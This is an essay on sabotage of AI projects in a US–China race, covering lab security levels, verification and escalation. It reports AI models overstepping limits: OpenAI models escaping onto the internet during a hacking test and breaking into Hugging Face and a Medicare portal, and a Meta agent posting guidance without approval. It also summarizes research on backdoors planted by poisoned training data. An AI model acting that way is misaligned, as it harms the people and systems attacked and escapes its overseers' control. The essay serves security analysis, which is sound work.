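Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where attackers can also publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs far fewer poisoned documents than researchers had assumed. They trained 72 models from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. One hundred documents failed, but 250 worked on every size of model, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents were only 0.00016 percent of the training text.

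The documents planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior set off by a trigger phrase. The models produced gibberish when they saw the phrase and wrote normally otherwise. A saboteur trying to slow a rival's research would need nearly the opposite, because the model is just as useful as before unless someone enters the phrase. In related tests on fine-tuning, the later stage of training that makes a model follow instructions, a backdoored model did about as well on standard benchmarks as a clean one.

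The backdoor may not last, either. In experiments with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the full process of turning a raw model into a finished product, or whether more complicated behaviors need more documents. Frontier models are also much larger than any they tested. To reduce a frontier model's general ability, an attacker would presumably have to spoil a noticeable share of its data or interfere with the training itself, and developers measure that ability all the time.

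Poisoning could do more harm to a government's trust in a model than to the model itself. Delaney suggests that China could put backdoors into American models, or merely claim to have, and that the United States might then be afraid to use them for military purposes. The claim would be easy to make and hard to disprove. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from a task force of security specialists, describes reliable detection of poisoned data as an unsolved problem. The draft would keep all outside data in a separate area until both software and people had checked it, but it acknowledges that the best current defenses would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

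### How long the delay would last

For an attack on a training run, a simple estimate is

delay = time since the last sound checkpoint + repair time.

A checkpoint is sound only if the developer saved it before the tampering began. Suppose an attacker starts corrupting a run, and the developer finds out either after one day or after six weeks. The repair times below are made up, but repairs would probably take longer after six weeks because engineers would have to work out when the tampering began and check everything the intruder might have changed. The last two rows compare the delays with an American lead of six to nine months.

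| | Found in a day | Found after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last sound checkpoint | 1 day | 42 days |
| Repair time | 3 days | 14 days |
| Total delay | 4 days | 56 days |
| Share of a six-month lead | 2 percent | 31 percent |
| Share of a nine-month lead | 1.5 percent | 20 percent |

In this comparison, quiet tampering delays the developer 14 times as long as an overt attack, mostly because the developer has to throw away six weeks of work. An overt attack could cause as long a delay only if repairs were slow. For example, if an attack disabled a site's cooling for three months and the developer had nowhere else to train, the delay would be longer than in either column.

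Even the eight-week delay would leave an American developer four to seven months ahead of its Chinese rivals. Erasing the lead would take four or five such attacks, and the victim would be on its guard after the first one it discovered. Delaney counts sabotage as effective only if it delays American AI development by at least six months, far longer than the delay from either attack in the table.

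The effect on the national lead could be smaller still. If the second-best American company is only a month behind the victim, the country's lead shrinks by at most a month, however long the victim is out of action. To shrink it further, an attacker would have to hit several companies at about the same time, or hit something they all depend on, such as a chip supplier or widely used software.

Six weeks is also a long time for sabotage to go unnoticed. After changing their code, ByteDance's engineers sometimes repeat several training steps to check that the results match exactly. Meta runs the same training steps more than once and compares the checkpoints to find faulty machines. An attacker could avoid some of these checks by doing less damage, but then the developer would lose less. But the constant changes to a training run make sabotage somewhat harder to notice. ByteDance recorded 9,582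 manual restarts in three months, mostly because engineers wanted to change the code or the data, and any of these changes might introduce an accidental fault.

If nobody found the tampering, the formula would not apply. The developer would finish with a disappointing model and might abandon a good design or spend months on another run. This could set the developer back more than anything in the table, but the attacker could not easily tell how much damage it had done.

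The estimate may also overstate the delay, because a developer that goes back to an old checkpoint keeps what its researchers have learned since. The developer could repeat the lost work faster by using chips from other projects. With twice as many chips, the six weeks might shrink to a little over three.

A delay would matter more during an intelligence recursion. If AI development ran ten times faster, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' illustration, losing eight weeks would set the leader back by about 18 months of progress at today's pace. But a rival that had not started its own recursion would still be months behind when the leader resumed, so the attacker would have to succeed again.

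### Stolen and published weights

Unlike damage that can be repaired, the theft of model weights is permanent, because the owner cannot delete a copy on someone else's computer. RAND (2024) reported that at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had already leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

An attacker could publish stolen weights to destroy a rival's lead. This would work quickly, but it would also give the model to terrorists and the attacker's other enemies. The victim would keep its staff and chips, so it could probably still build the next model first.

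Many developers, especially Chinese ones, publish their models' weights. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 drew attention for matching models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Once people had downloaded it, an attack on its developer could not remove their copies. RAND likewise says that protecting particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Sabotage can therefore delay only models that do not exist yet or that their owners have kept private.

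Protecting a private model against theft conflicts somewhat with protecting it against destruction. RAND advises companies to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, because each extra copy could be stolen. But an attacker who wanted to delete the model would then have fewer copies to find.

### How secure the laboratories are

RAND's report also introduced the scale that most of the industry now uses, which runs from Security Level 1 (SL1) to SL5. The lowest levels should stop amateurs and opportunistic criminals. A company at SL3 can probably stop organized crime and disloyal employees, and one at SL4 can probably stop most routine operations by leading intelligence services. SL5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. In 2024 RAND said SL5 was "currently not possible".

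SL5 remained out of reach in 2026. The task force behind the draft standard wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, while *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that reaching it will take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. Both timelines may be too late for the developers who need SL5 most. The draft standard is mainly for a company approaching fully automated AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028.

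Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion. As of December 2025, Anthropic did not promise to keep out such an attacker. The passages of its policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cover criminals, company insiders and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods, but not new attacks that a state designs for one target. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later. According to the blog ailabwatch, Anthropic and its competitors are probably not on track to stop state-level theft by 2027, and companies will probably abandon expensive security plans.

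The think tank IAPS judges in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that new AI data centers are also not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Government standards are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) in July, and a NIST workshop agenda (2026) from the same month lists talks on an SL3 standard and an SL5 standard.

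Protection against theft is not a reliable measure of protection against sabotage. RAND's 2024 report covers only the theft of weights, not tampering or outages, whereas Thiergart and colleagues include tampering and outages among the threats their standard should cover. Some defenses, such as cutting a training network off from the internet, work against both theft and sabotage, but others don't. For example, a device that limits how much data can leave a building makes it hard to steal a model several terabytes in size, but it doesn't stop an intruder from deleting that model.

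### What protection costs

According to RAND, SL4 requires companies to give up much more productivity and convenience than the lower levels do. SL5 is stricter still. It requires eight independent layers of security and bars staff from connecting an outside device to an isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether such strict security would be worth it. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

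Protecting a company's methods would change how its researchers live and work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies defending against the most capable states to need isolated buildings, intensive background checks, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures could take years to prepare.

If such rules slowed a developer's research by 10 percent, for example, the developer would lose about five weeks a year. The rules would then save time overall only if they prevented an eight-week delay at least once every year and a half. They would be worth more if they also stopped a rival from stealing the results, which is the main reason companies consider them.

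Strict security can also make a project easier to stop. The draft SL5 standard requires each group of machines with access to the most sensitive weights to be in a single building, and staff must carry large transfers between buildings on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training across several sites, and they have asked for ideas on how to avoid the problem. A developer that followed the rule would make its weights harder to steal, but an attack on one power supply could halt its training.

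It is easier to run a finished model securely than to train a new one securely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that companies could build SL5 sites for running models with existing technology, and recommends them mainly for national security and emergency services. But these sites would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, so researchers who change their code every day could hardly work in them.

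Data centers deep underground are the most expensive protection anyone has seriously discussed. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that they would take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones. If an ordinary site takes two years, building underground would add four to eight years, many times the current American lead. The site would then be very hard to enlarge if the next generation of models needed ten times as many chips. Hackers could still get in, so building underground makes sense mainly for a government that expects missile attacks.

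A developer that suspects an intrusion also has to decide whether to stop training while it investigates. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the expense of idle time complicates this decision. A company in a close race might let a suspicious run continue, which would benefit a patient attacker.

### AI as burglar and guard

AI has made it easier to break into computer systems. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. In April 2026 it announced that a newer model, Mythos, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. *Scaling Intelligence*, Nguyen's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that one motivated person with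 a frontier model can now replicate attacks that once required an intelligence service.

Sabotaging a well-defended AI project would probably take more than finding software flaws. The builders of Stuxnet needed years of spying to learn how their target worked, and finding a flaw in an operating system would have been only part of the job. AI could help saboteurs make sense of stolen documents, but it cannot by itself recruit an employee or get someone into a building that has no internet connection.

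Defenders have the same tools. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser in a single evaluation, work that Nguyen says would have taken elite researchers years. He still thinks attackers may have the advantage, because a single remaining way in is enough for them and most organizations still install fixes at a human pace. An AI developer can reduce that advantage by running as little software as possible on its most sensitive machines, as the draft SL5 standard requires, which leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find.

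Who gains more also depends on who has the better models. In July 2026 the best American models got much further in a simulated network attack than China's Kimi K3, so American developers could search their own systems with stronger AI than most Chinese attackers would have. This advantage could be lost, because Chinese hackers have already used American models and could steal better ones. China has weaker AI for checking its own projects, and American intelligence agencies could presumably use the strongest models against them.

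AI systems that work inside a laboratory may give attackers another way to break in. In March 2026 an AI agent at Meta posted incorrect guidance on an internal forum without its operator's approval, and an employee who followed it exposed sensitive data for nearly two hours. That was an accident, but an attacker who gained control of such an agent might be able to use all the access the company had given it. Thiergart and colleagues classify a compromised model as an insider threat, but the first version of their standard includes no defenses designed specifically for that threat.

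## Could a state tell in time that a rival is close?

Sabotage would usually delay a rival by only weeks or months, so its timing matters. A government that attacks too early damages a project that might never have become dangerous, but if it waits too long, the developer may already have copied the finished model. The government therefore needs warnings that are early and reliable enough to act on.

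### Four obstacles to watching a rival

MAIM requires the United States and China to follow each other's AI development closely. Jason Ross Arnold, in an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, gives four reasons to expect them to do it badly.

Intelligence agencies may focus on chips, data centers and computing power because these are the easiest to count, and miss better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from less data, which can matter just as much. Arnold's example is R1, the model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, which cost much less to develop than the leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, even though DeepSeek had described the cheap model underlying it in a public paper a few weeks earlier. A government project probably wouldn't publish such a paper.

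A laboratory could also make a sudden breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened. A government with an unclear report of a breakthrough can wait for better information and risk being too late, or attack and risk starting a conflict over a breakthrough that never happened. Each side knows that the other faces this choice, which gives both a reason to attack first.

A state has more to monitor when its rival's AI development is spread across many laboratories. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites. He still thinks China has an easier task than the United States because security at the American companies is poor. American agencies can examine the models that Chinese companies publish, but they would find it harder to get inside the companies.

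Spying can provoke a rival. An intruder who learns how far a project has progressed can usually also copy some of its methods, so the victim cannot tell whether the intruder is monitoring the project, stealing from it, or preparing to sabotage it. The victim may respond by becoming more secretive or by spreading false information that makes its project look less advanced than it is.

These problems lead to two kinds of error. In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage a superintelligence project, but the chips are for a national cloud computing service. In an example of a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first. A government can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but it needs better information to reduce both.

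### How much a warning is worth

Even a fairly good warning sign will usually be wrong if the danger is rare. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is near a dangerous threshold, and that a sign such as a sudden change in how the rival uses its chips appears 80 percent of the time when it is near and 10 percent of the time when it is not. Out of 1,000 such situations, the rival would be near the threshold in 50, and the sign would appear in 40 of those. It would also appear in 95 of the other 950, so only 40 of the 135 warnings, or about 30 percent, would be right.

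| What changes in the example | Chance that the rival is near the threshold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 percent |
| The sign appears in every true case | 34 percent |
| The sign appears in only 1 percent of false cases | 81 percent |
| The chance before the warning was 1 percent | 7 percent |
| The chance before the warning was 20 percent | 67 percent |
| A second, independent sign of the same quality also appears | 77 percent |

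Eliminating false alarms helps a state judge whether a rival is close far more than catching the last few true cases does. A second sign also helps a lot, but only if it is independent of the first. A chip stockpile and a new power line, for example, may not be independent, because both could belong to the same harmless cloud project.

The more projects a government watches, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If it watched a dozen harmless laboratories, each with an independent 10 percent chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 72 percent.

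A government might still attack on a warning that was probably false. The earlier calculation of when an attack is worthwhile used invented numbers, in which a 30 percent chance that the rival had a dangerous lead gave an expected benefit of 12 and an expected cost of 10. If being near the threshold meant having such a lead, the expected benefit would be only 2 before the warning and about 12 after it. The attack would then be worthwhile, even though seven in ten such attacks would hit a project that was not close.

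The government would do better to wait for a second sign if it had time. The expected benefit of an attack would rise to about 31 if the sign appeared and fall to about 3 if it did not. This assumes that the government knows how reliable its signs are, which nobody can measure yet because no country is known to have crossed such a threshold.

### What outsiders could see of a recursion

MAIM's main red line is an intelligence recursion. In a post quoted in David Abecassis's essay for MIRI, Hendrycks describes this as thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, and says rivals could probably detect and disrupt it over months.

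From the outside, a data center running AI systems that do research would look much like one running AI systems that answer customers' questions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how well people still oversee it. The paper suggests that outside organizations could start with two of them: the number of researchers a company employs, and how it divides its computing power among different activities. A company that was automating its research might need fewer people and use more of its chips to run its own models internally. But cutting costs or testing a new product could produce the same changes.

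The more revealing measures, such as how researchers spend their time and which actions AI systems may take without human approval, depend on company records. Spies could steal some of these records. If American companies have as few secrets from China as Hendrycks thinks, Beijing may be able to detect a recursion in the United States more easily than Washington could detect one in China.

Complete records would not settle the question either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that such measures tend to lag behind events, and that it is hard to say what value indicates too much risk. If a company cannot tell when its own automation has gone too far, a foreign intelligence agency is unlikely to be able to tell either.

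Automation has also been gradual so far. By March 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, AI was generating half of the new code at Google, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing almost all their coding to AI. AI has also made some progress at choosing what to study, which is a different skill. In one early experiment, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

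If this continues, a recursion may be the last small step in a process that has been going on for years. Delaney calls it a "fuzzy and continuous" red line, and he and Abecassis warn of "salami slicing", in which a developer advances in steps too small to justify an attack. A company could also keep a few people to approve the AI's plans, which might give it most of the speed of a recursion without its research ever being fully autonomous. Abecassis would avoid the problem by drawing the line much earlier, at chips and data centers.

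### Days, months or years

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to last months to years, while Abecassis fears it could last only days or weeks. There are some reasons to expect the longer period. Chan and colleagues note that limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into a company's work could hold back the acceleration, although they think at least some speedup is plausible.

A saboteur would have less time to act than the recursion lasts. If spies needed three months to notice a recursion and two more to confirm it, and leaders then took a month to decide, six months of the recursion would have passed before sabotage could begin.

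| Length of the recursion | Time left to attack |
|---|---|
| Three weeks | None; it ends before anyone notices |
| Nine months | Three months |
| Two years | Eighteen months |

Stuxnet took about three years from plan to damage, so even three months of warning would be enough only if the attackers were already inside the rival's systems. They would also want to act well before the recursion ends, because a recursion that speeds up makes much of its progress in its last months. Unless a state had prepared its sabotage long in advance, it would therefore need the recursion to take years rather than several months.

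### Whether a vague red line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think deterrence needs a precise red line. They point out that laws often use deliberately vague words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people, whereas tax law, which avoids such words, is unusually fragile. Delaney notes that no NATO country has said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do to be shot down, but that Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew nobody would shoot.

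These examples show that a vague threat can make a developer cautious. A company that does not know how much automation Beijing will tolerate may automate much less than Beijing would allow.

The government making the threat has to decide whether to carry it out, which is a different problem. A state watching for a recursion would have to judge a rival on partial evidence, with no court to correct it. By contrast, radar can show where a Russian aircraft is, and a court hears evidence from both sides before it decides what was reasonable. Hendrycks and Khoja think continuing talks would make the lines clearer over time. That would help with disagreements about what is allowed, but less with uncertainty about what a rival is doing.

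Hendrycks and Khoja respond to Arnold the same way they respond to the RAND critics, by blaming the race itself. Even if they are correct, a state still has to identify the right projects before it can sabotage them.

### The danger of a long wait

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks that uncertainty about AI is more dangerous than AGI itself. In her chapter of the 2025 Perry World House collection, she describes a "pre-AGI zone" in which governments know that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell their rivals' progress or intentions, and so are likely to assume the worst. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

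She concludes that faster progress could make the world safer if rivals could follow it, because governments would spend less time guessing. Once AGI arrived, it could help them simulate crises and see how an adversary might interpret a threat, although she accepts that its mistakes could also mislead them.

Suppose each year in this zone carries a 2 percent chance that a government attacks by mistake. The chance of at least one such attack is then 33 percent over 20 years and 10 percent over five. But a faster race could make each year more dangerous, since governments would have less time to check their warnings. If the yearly risk rose to 6 percent, the five-year figure would be 27 percent, and most of the benefit of a shorter race would be gone. At 8 percent, five years would be slightly riskier than 20 years at 2 percent.

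Kreps assumes enough openness for governments and competing companies to see test results and the size of training runs. Her argument depends heavily on this assumption, because a fast race in secret would be the situation that Arnold fears. She admits that a state could be at a disadvantage if it were open while its rival hid its work, and that China might prefer secrecy. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that racing makes developers cut corners on safety and security, and the editors ask whether it would also make them less open.

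The length of the ambiguous period is also uncertain. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years. If Brundage's much faster forecast is more accurate, the world is already well into the period, and it will be short even if no one tries to hurry.

### What verification could add

Verification would help most by reducing false alarms. If inspectors could confirm that a suspicious data center was only serving customers, the false alarm rate in the example above might fall from 10 percent to 1 percent, and four in five warnings would be correct. *Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 essay by Panda and James McKeon, also describes good verification as a way to keep governments from planning for the worst. It adds that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has.

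Nuclear tests are relatively easy to detect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes an international network of about 300 stations that pick up the sound waves and airborne particles the tests produce. AI training produces no signal as distinctive, but large data centers need a lot of power and cooling.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sites that large have cooling equipment that looks too big for their fairly small buildings. In one test, a computer program identified every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. A cluster of 100 chips fits in a shipping container with ordinary-looking air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could hide even a site with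 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Such a site could use its own power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply. It also reports that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site three years from now could do about four times as much computing as it can today.

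Whether a small hidden cluster matters depends on the red line. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would be small for a frontier project, but it could exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement in little more than a day. People may be better than satellites at revealing small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that whistleblower programs could still work if a developer split its project among small clusters.

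A government that has found a data center still needs access to learn what the chips are doing. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 to show how hard it is to agree on access. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not the result of scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

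Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, draws three lessons from the history of arms control:

- Access that reassures one side may expose the other's secrets. An inspector who checks a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its chips and which sites do military work.
- Better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors. Even bare records of chip use could reveal a laboratory's schedule when combined with satellite images and hiring data.
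- No instrument can decide how much verification is enough. Opponents of a test ban could point out that a country might muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity, and treat that possibility as a reason to reject the whole agreement.

These problems reinforce one another. Fear of spying leads a country to limit access, the remaining doubt gives opponents at home a reason to demand more access, and that demand increases the fear of spying. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also conclude that AI is poorly suited to arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI systems recognizably different, for example with special hardware. That might reduce some false alarms, but an automated research project in a private company could still look entirely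 civilian.

Daley considers a less ambitious agreement than MIRI's, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but neither would have to stop. He warns that finding a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model would provide "information, not a warning", so monitoring has to happen during the run. The agreement would also need updating, because developers can now improve a model's performance without more training by giving it more computing power when it is used. Recursive self-improvement using existing models could therefore make considerable progress before it triggered a declaration.

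The leading country also has to want the agreement. Daley thinks both sides could agree to warn each other if neither expected a small lead to last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent dominance would have little reason to give its rival time to react, so such an agreement is least likely when the follower most needs it.

Preparations for monitoring could start before governments are ready to agree to it. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying a complete nuclear test ban. Daley thinks that pace would be too slow for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, at first unofficial or by each country separately, to measure what monitoring can detect, what secrets it reveals and how quickly it gives warning.

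## Would sabotage stay limited, and would mutual vulnerability be stable?

A government that sabotages a rival's AI project will probably be acting on incomplete evidence, and it will hope that the dispute ends there. It has some reason to, because states have hacked each other for decades without going to war over it, but few of those attacks deprived the victim of anything it considered essential.

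### The record of restraint

In 2017 Russian military hackers released a destructive worm called NotPetya in Ukraine. It spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by an American estimate. Western governments publicly blamed Russia, imposed sanctions and filed criminal charges. Iran responded even more mildly to Stuxnet and never took the matter to an international body. An essay on The Republic of Agora (2025) calls American responses to cyberattacks "slow and limited", citing the response to the theft of terabytes of data from State Department networks.

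Leaders hold back from retaliating after a hack because it seldom kills anyone, engineers can usually repair the damage, and the public won't demand revenge if it never hears about the attack.

Governments may also have responded mildly because most of these attacks achieved little. Michael Sulmeyer, a former senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that cyber operations have rarely had the broad and lasting effects theorists expected. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, work around secrecy rules, and assemble enough experts. Sulmeyer thinks AI could change this. If it does, those mild responses will be a poor guide to how a government would respond to a much more damaging attack.

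American policy may change too. The essay on The Republic of Agora treats the weak responses as a mistake and argues that policymakers should stop being afraid to use cyber operations as a foreign policy tool.

### Why an attack on AI might be different

The United States is the most likely target of sabotage, and its leaders hear the most about superintelligence. China's leaders probably do not yet see AI as a matter of survival, but American companies have been telling the US government for years that it might be. A president who believed them would treat a ruined training run as more serious than the theft of State Department files.

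Leaders might also have less time to respond. Britain and the United States took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. If an intelligence recursion lasted nine months, a victim attacked at the start would, at that pace, not name its attacker until the recursion was nearly over.

The victim would also have good reason to expect more attacks, because erasing the American lead would probably take several. Officials who found one would therefore be deciding how to respond to a campaign.

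A violent response is still not certain. The leading country has the most to lose from a war in which both sides bomb data centers, and its most urgent job after an attack would be to remove the intruders from its networks and resume training. A government that thought it was winning the AI race might well choose not to retaliate.

### From one hack to a war

Chinese hackers could spend six weeks corrupting a training run at an American company while the two countries are quarreling over Taiwan.

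After the company's engineers find the tampering, investigators search more widely and find Chinese intruders at the utility that supplies the data center. That would not be surprising. According to *Red Kraken*, an account of an exercise at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon has kept access to American communications, energy, transportation and water systems, and analysts think it was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. The intruders at the utility might be there to stop the data center or to black out a region at the start of a war, and their software would probably look the same in either case.

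Washington next has to decide whom to blame. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes exercises in which participants played the president's most senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants found that they needed to know who was responsible before they could settle on an international response. The United States might retaliate if China was behind such an attack, but if an AI had escaped from its makers, the United States would want China's help to contain it and would lose that help by retaliating.

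Suppose that the evidence points to China and the president wants to retaliate in kind. American hackers can do this quickly only if they are already inside a Chinese developer's systems. If they aren't, or if the president thinks a spoiled training run is too mild a punishment, the power supply to a Chinese data center is an obvious alternative target. Attacking it could also cut off power to homes and hospitals, and people could die. Chinese leaders would then have to judge, as the Americans did earlier, whether the attack was about AI or the start of a war over Taiwan. If they decided it was the start of a war, they might want to use their missiles and their access to American infrastructure before they lost them.

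The path from a covert operation to a war has about five steps: discovery, blame, retaliation in kind, attacks on power or other civilian systems, and military force. Either government could stop at any of these points. If each step has a 50 percent chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of reaching military force is about 3 percent; if each has an 80 percent chance, it is about 33 percent. An existing crisis would probably raise all of these chances at once, so an operation that is fairly safe in a quiet year could be very dangerous during a crisis.

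### A rehearsal over Taiwan

On July 21, 2026, a bipartisan group of members from two House of Representatives committees played Washington in the CSIS exercise. An AI agent called Red Kraken, trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, Chinese forces had effectively quarantined Taiwan, and American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the United States would need in order to mobilize.

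Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI, such as logistics planning software. A side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. This rule favors an attacker who concentrates tokens on a few targets. For example, if each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on every target, the attacker can win four targets by putting five on each.

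The American team did spread its defenses, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports. It disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running. In the second move, it attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the computer services that connect shippers with the government. In the third, it attacked AI-enabled logistics software that the Americans had left undefended and corrupted the data used to forecast demand and schedule cargo.

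The agent was trying to gain time more than to do permanent damage. Part of the delay would have come from American leaders having to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or starting one.

On the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state tampers quietly before it breaks things openly. The agent did the reverse, openly disrupting ports first and quietly corrupting data later. A victim that found corrupted data could not safely conclude that its opponent was still at an early stage of escalation.

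The exercise is weak evidence of how far a conflict would go, because in the published account the American team only defended. CSIS recommends that future games vary the risk of escalation. CSIS also considers the agent effective at mimicking Beijing, but this is hard to confirm without a real Taiwan crisis for comparison.

Some specialists are warier of such games. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame relying on language models should inform policy without a safety case that others can audit. One of his worries is that a model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Counting tokens avoids some of that problem. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI play two nuclear-armed countries with a long border dispute. They think nobody yet knows what causes escalation in such games.

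### Commercial data centers as military targets

The Iranian strikes of March 1, 2026 were the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers. The strikes took two of Amazon's three "availability zones" in the United Arab Emirates offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon builds these zones separately so that its customers can keep working if one fails, but The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that about 60 of its services in the region were disrupted. Spare sites protect less well against an enemy who can hit several of them on the same day than against a fire or a power cut.

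The strikes also showed how hard it is to separate a civilian data center from a military one. The Pentagon runs some of its networks on the same commercial systems that serve banks and ride-hailing apps (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). News organizations reported that American forces had used Anthropic's Claude, running on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. It is not publicly known whether the Iranian attacks disrupted any military work.

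A state that set out to stop a training run could therefore also disable systems its rival uses to fight, and the rival might reasonably take that for the start of a war. The mixing also gives a country at war a reason to bomb AI data centers even if it doesn't care who builds superintelligence first. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, expects such attacks to become more common as AI becomes more important, and not only in the Middle East.

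The Iranian case is less informative about whether a hack could grow into a war, because the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran when its drones hit the data centers.

### Accidents that look like attacks

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while the company was testing their hacking skills. According to CSIS, the models found a way onto the internet and compromised the site to complete the test, using stolen credentials together with previously unknown software flaws.

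Hugging Face is an American company, and the incident caused only embarrassment. If the models had targeted a Chinese AI developer instead, Beijing would have seen an American company's AI use stolen credentials and undisclosed software flaws to break into a Chinese laboratory. The first stage of sabotage would look the same. OpenAI would have said it was an accident, but a saboteur would also say that, so the explanation alone would not have ruled out sabotage.

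In another case, an OpenAI model got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). News that the model had hacked into government servers broke that month, on the second day of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, as Cory Alpert recounts in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026). He worries that an AI system could start a war that neither the US nor China wants. Australia is an American ally and could be patient. If China had found such an intrusion by itself during a crisis, it might have had to decide how to respond long before an explanation arrived.

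A government could also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. Large training clusters break down many times a day, so investigators looking for signs of sabotage during a crisis would always find suspicious failures.

A direct line between the two governments would help in all of these cases, but only if each side believed what the other said. It would probably help more if developers reported their accidents within hours, because an explanation is easier to believe when it comes before the accusation.

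### Who gains from striking first

Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects left exposed to sabotage, whereas Mazarr wants them protected.

A simple example helps to compare the two. The United States starts seven months ahead of China. A successful attack costs an unprotected country six months and a protected one only one month. (The delays are invented.)

| Who is protected | American lead after China attacks | American lead after the United States attacks | American lead after each attacks once |
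|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 month | 13 months | 7 months |
| Both | 6 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| Only the United States | 6 months | 13 months | 12 months |
| Only China | 1 month | 8 months | 2 months |

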